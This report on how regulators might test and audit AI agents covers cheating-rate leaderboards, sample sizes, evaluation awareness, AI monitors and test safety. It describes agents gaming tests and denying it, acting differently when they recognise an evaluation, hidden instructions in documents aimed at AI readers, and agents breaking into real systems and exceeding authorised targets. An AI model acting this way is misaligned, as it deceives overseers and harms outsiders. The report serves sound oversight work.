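In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that puts rival models through the same tests. Its cheating test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. The share of runs in which the agent cheated ranges from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of developers' training data.

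A regulator can learn from this what is achievable. If one supplier's agent cheats in fewer than 1% of runs, a supplier whose agent cheats in half of them can hardly argue that the fault is unavoidable. The regulator also learns where to look first. It has to look at models rather than companies, because Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A result can also go out of date with the next version, as the rate fell from 14.1% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Claude Opus 5.5.

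A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's at avoiding cheating but were among the best at resisting harmful instructions hidden in the material they read. Gray Swan funds its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building new tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. A regulator would therefore want to repeat some of its tests.

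### How many runs are enough

Small differences in such a ranking may be luck. Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal, which is about what 140 independent runs would give. To have an 80% chance of telling two models' rates apart, with a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, evaluators need

runs per model ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

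where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For rates of 1% and 4%, this gives 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0009, or about 420 runs of each model.

Checking one model against a fixed limit takes fewer runs. Suppose the authority runs a model 200 times and fails it if it cheats five times or more. A model that cheats in 1% of runs on average would fail about 5% of the time, and a model that cheats in 4% of runs would pass about 10% of the time. With only 25 runs, the 4% model would have a 36% chance of never cheating.

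These figures assume the runs are independent. Two hundred repeats of the shared storage task would measure how the agent handles shared storage but give little information about how it handles customer refunds. For the same money, the authority learns more from 200 different scenarios run once each than from ten scenarios run twenty times each.

### Models that cheat on the test

Cheating can also distort tests of other things, such as hacking ability. In AISI's tests, a model has to follow set rules while finding a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. Every model AISI checked sometimes broke the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the test software for it. If the cheating goes undetected, the model appears more capable than it is. AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

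Cheating can greatly inflate scores. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs for cheating. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so the models honestly solved only 26.1% of the tasks.

The strictest instructions, which listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure, cut the models' cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more after a warning. But each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

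Asking a model whether it has cheated is unreliable. AISI found that models did not consistently admit cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five models would not admit it at all. Evaluators can get better evidence by planting a shortcut in the task that leaves a trace when a model takes it, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does. A program can then count the violations without anyone interpreting a transcript, but it will miss any shortcut that the evaluators did not think of.

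### Volkswagen and behaviour that changes under test

A product can also pass an honestly run and scored test, then behave differently in use. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers, so its wheels turn while nobody steers. The software used signs like this to switch the pollution controls fully on during tests, and it turned them down on the road.

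Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2013 by putting portable measuring equipment in the cars and driving them around California. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The researchers tested only three cars, one of them a BMW that mostly met the limit, but a small sample is enough to detect a gap this large. Regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation before it admitted the deception in September 2015. The EU has since added a road test to the approval of new car models.

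AI models show signs of something similar. Several recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe models that recognise some evaluations. For example, a model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. Unlike at Volkswagen, this can happen without anyone programming it. The developer may not know how the model behaves when a scenario looks real, and a law against deliberate deception would not apply.

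Suppose a model cheats on 5% of ordinary tasks, recognises four out of five tests as tests, and never cheats on the ones it recognises. Evaluators would measure a cheating rate of 1%. Running 10,000 tests instead of 400 would make that estimate more precise but would not reveal the 5% rate on ordinary tasks.

Developers' own tests of past faults have a related weakness. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced that fault, but weaker evidence about faults it didn't know about when it wrote the test.

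### Testing what people actually use

Sampling a model's ordinary work is the equivalent of driving the cars on the road. A supplier could draw transcripts at random under the authority's supervision, remove the names, and let officials check them for violations. This is slower than a test, and reading applicants' CVs raises a privacy problem, but there is no test for the model to recognise.

Public complaints are easier to collect, but they can't replace a sample. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, 17.2% of which involve destructive actions such as deleting data. An AI model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. It is also unknown how many tasks the same agents completed without trouble, so the reports can't show how often agents misbehave. They are still a good source of realistic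 test scenarios.

An authority can also test without warning. Its officials could open accounts as ordinary customers and submit tasks that look like normal work, so that the provider cannot give them special treatment. The authority can still disclose how much it will test. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model an auditor who checks whether a company has really removed people's data from a trained model, and find that the auditor gets better value by disclosing how intensively it will test. An authority could likewise announce that it will run 200 tests a year on every widely used recruitment product, while keeping the dates and scenarios secret.

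The auditor in this model also finds a violation if a single test fails, which would be risky in practice. If each test wrongly fails an honest company 2% of the time, an honest company that faces 30 tests has a 45% chance of being falsely accused.

Finally, the authority has to check that the deployed model is the one it tested. It can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's file, and compare it with the hash of the file on the provider's servers. If it can't see the servers, it can send the same several hundred questions to the tested model and the live product and look for a shift in the answers. Judging by the ARC scores, it should compare the harness as well. This check would not have caught Volkswagen, because the cars on the road had the same software as the cars in the laboratory.

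### AI systems as inspectors

Reading transcripts and documents takes most of the staff time in this kind of work. If an official needed three hours for each deployer's file, reading all 50,000 would take 18,750 working days, more than twice as many as the example authority's 40 inspectors work in a year. If computing cost €2 per file, an AI model could read them all for €100,000, about the cost of 20 inspections.

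AISI already uses an AI model to read the transcripts of its tests. Staff tried this monitor on cases of cheating they had found by hand to see how often it missed them. They also revised it several times to reduce false alarms. AISI still treats the monitor's counts of cheating as a minimum, and people review transcripts before it publishes a capability result.

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, built a similar tool and discovered models that had found published solutions or gamed the scoring program. According to Kouremetis, CAISI found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from one set of hacking tasks. Kouremetis calls the true level an order of magnitude worse, based on the 37.1% in the later study. The comparison is rough, because the later study used other models and counted cheating as a share of passes rather than of all logs. But an authority that trusted the lower figure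 might have decided that cheating wasn't worth checking for.

AI auditors can also investigate a model by questioning it. Anthropic reported in July 2025 that when researchers deliberately trained a fault into a model, an AI agent found it in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Models have improved a great deal since then, and combining attempts should still help because repeating an AI investigation is cheap.

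*AIReg-Bench* (2025) is an early test of whether AI models can assess compliance documents. Legal experts rated how well 120 AI-written extracts of technical documentation for fictional systems complied with the AI Act, and the best AI models gave ratings close to the experts'. This is encouraging for using AI to read such documents, but a document can describe human oversight that never takes place. Firms can now use AI to write false but well-written documentation, which an AI reader would pass.

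Firms might also hide instructions in their documents for the AI that reads them. In Gray Swan's tests of such attacks, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 94.3% of the time against one Nvidia model. An authority would therefore need to choose a model that resists these attacks, preferably one not made by a company it is inspecting.

### Screening all 50,000 deployers

Suppose every deployer sends the example authority its documents and a summary of its logs, and software screens them all. The software catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant firms. The result depends heavily on how common the violation is.

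| | 20% of deployers violate | 1% of deployers violate |
|---|---|---|
| Violators flagged | 8,000 | 400 |
| Compliant firms flagged | 2,000 | 2,475 |
| All flagged firms | 10,000 | 2,875 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 14% |

For the rare violation, six out of seven flagged firms have done nothing wrong. If an official spends two hours on each flag, checking them all takes about 720 working days, most of them spent on innocent firms. The authority can tolerate this, but only if a flag leads to a polite question and not a fine.

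For the common violation, sorting 10,000 flags takes 2,500 days, which leaves 6,300 days, enough for about 715 visits. Screening would find 8,000 violators, compared with the roughly 100 a year that inspectors now catch through 1,000 random visits with a 50% detection rate. But screening doesn't make violations easier to prove. If a contested fine takes 60 days, fining all 8,000 violators would take 480,000 days, more than 50 times what the inspectors have.

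The authority would have to settle most cases by letter. It could tell each flagged firm what appears to be wrong, give it two months to correct the problem or explain, and visit a random selection of the firms that claim to have corrected it. The visits are needed because a firm that saves €40,000 a year by not overseeing its software might send better documents instead of starting to oversee it.

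People also have to check the software. The authority could use 200 of its visits on randomly chosen firms that the software did not flag. If the software misses 20% of violators, as assumed, about 5% of the unflagged firms are violators, or about ten of the 200 visited. Inspectors who notice half of them will find about five. Finding twelve would suggest that the software misses half of all violators.

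These figures assume an accuracy that nobody has yet shown on real deployers' files, so the authority should first test the software on a few hundred firms its inspectors have already visited.

### Tests that cause harm

Testing an AI agent can harm outsiders, which a factory inspection seldom does. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

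Government testers have had the same problem. AISI once set a hacking task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. In August, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests.

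Testers can reduce the danger by cutting the test off from the internet, but this makes the test less realistic and easier for a model to detect. An authority that orders such a test should have someone other than the test's designer confirm that the isolation works, and have someone watching who can stop the test. It should also decide beforehand who will compensate any outsiders harmed by the test, because they never agreed to take part.
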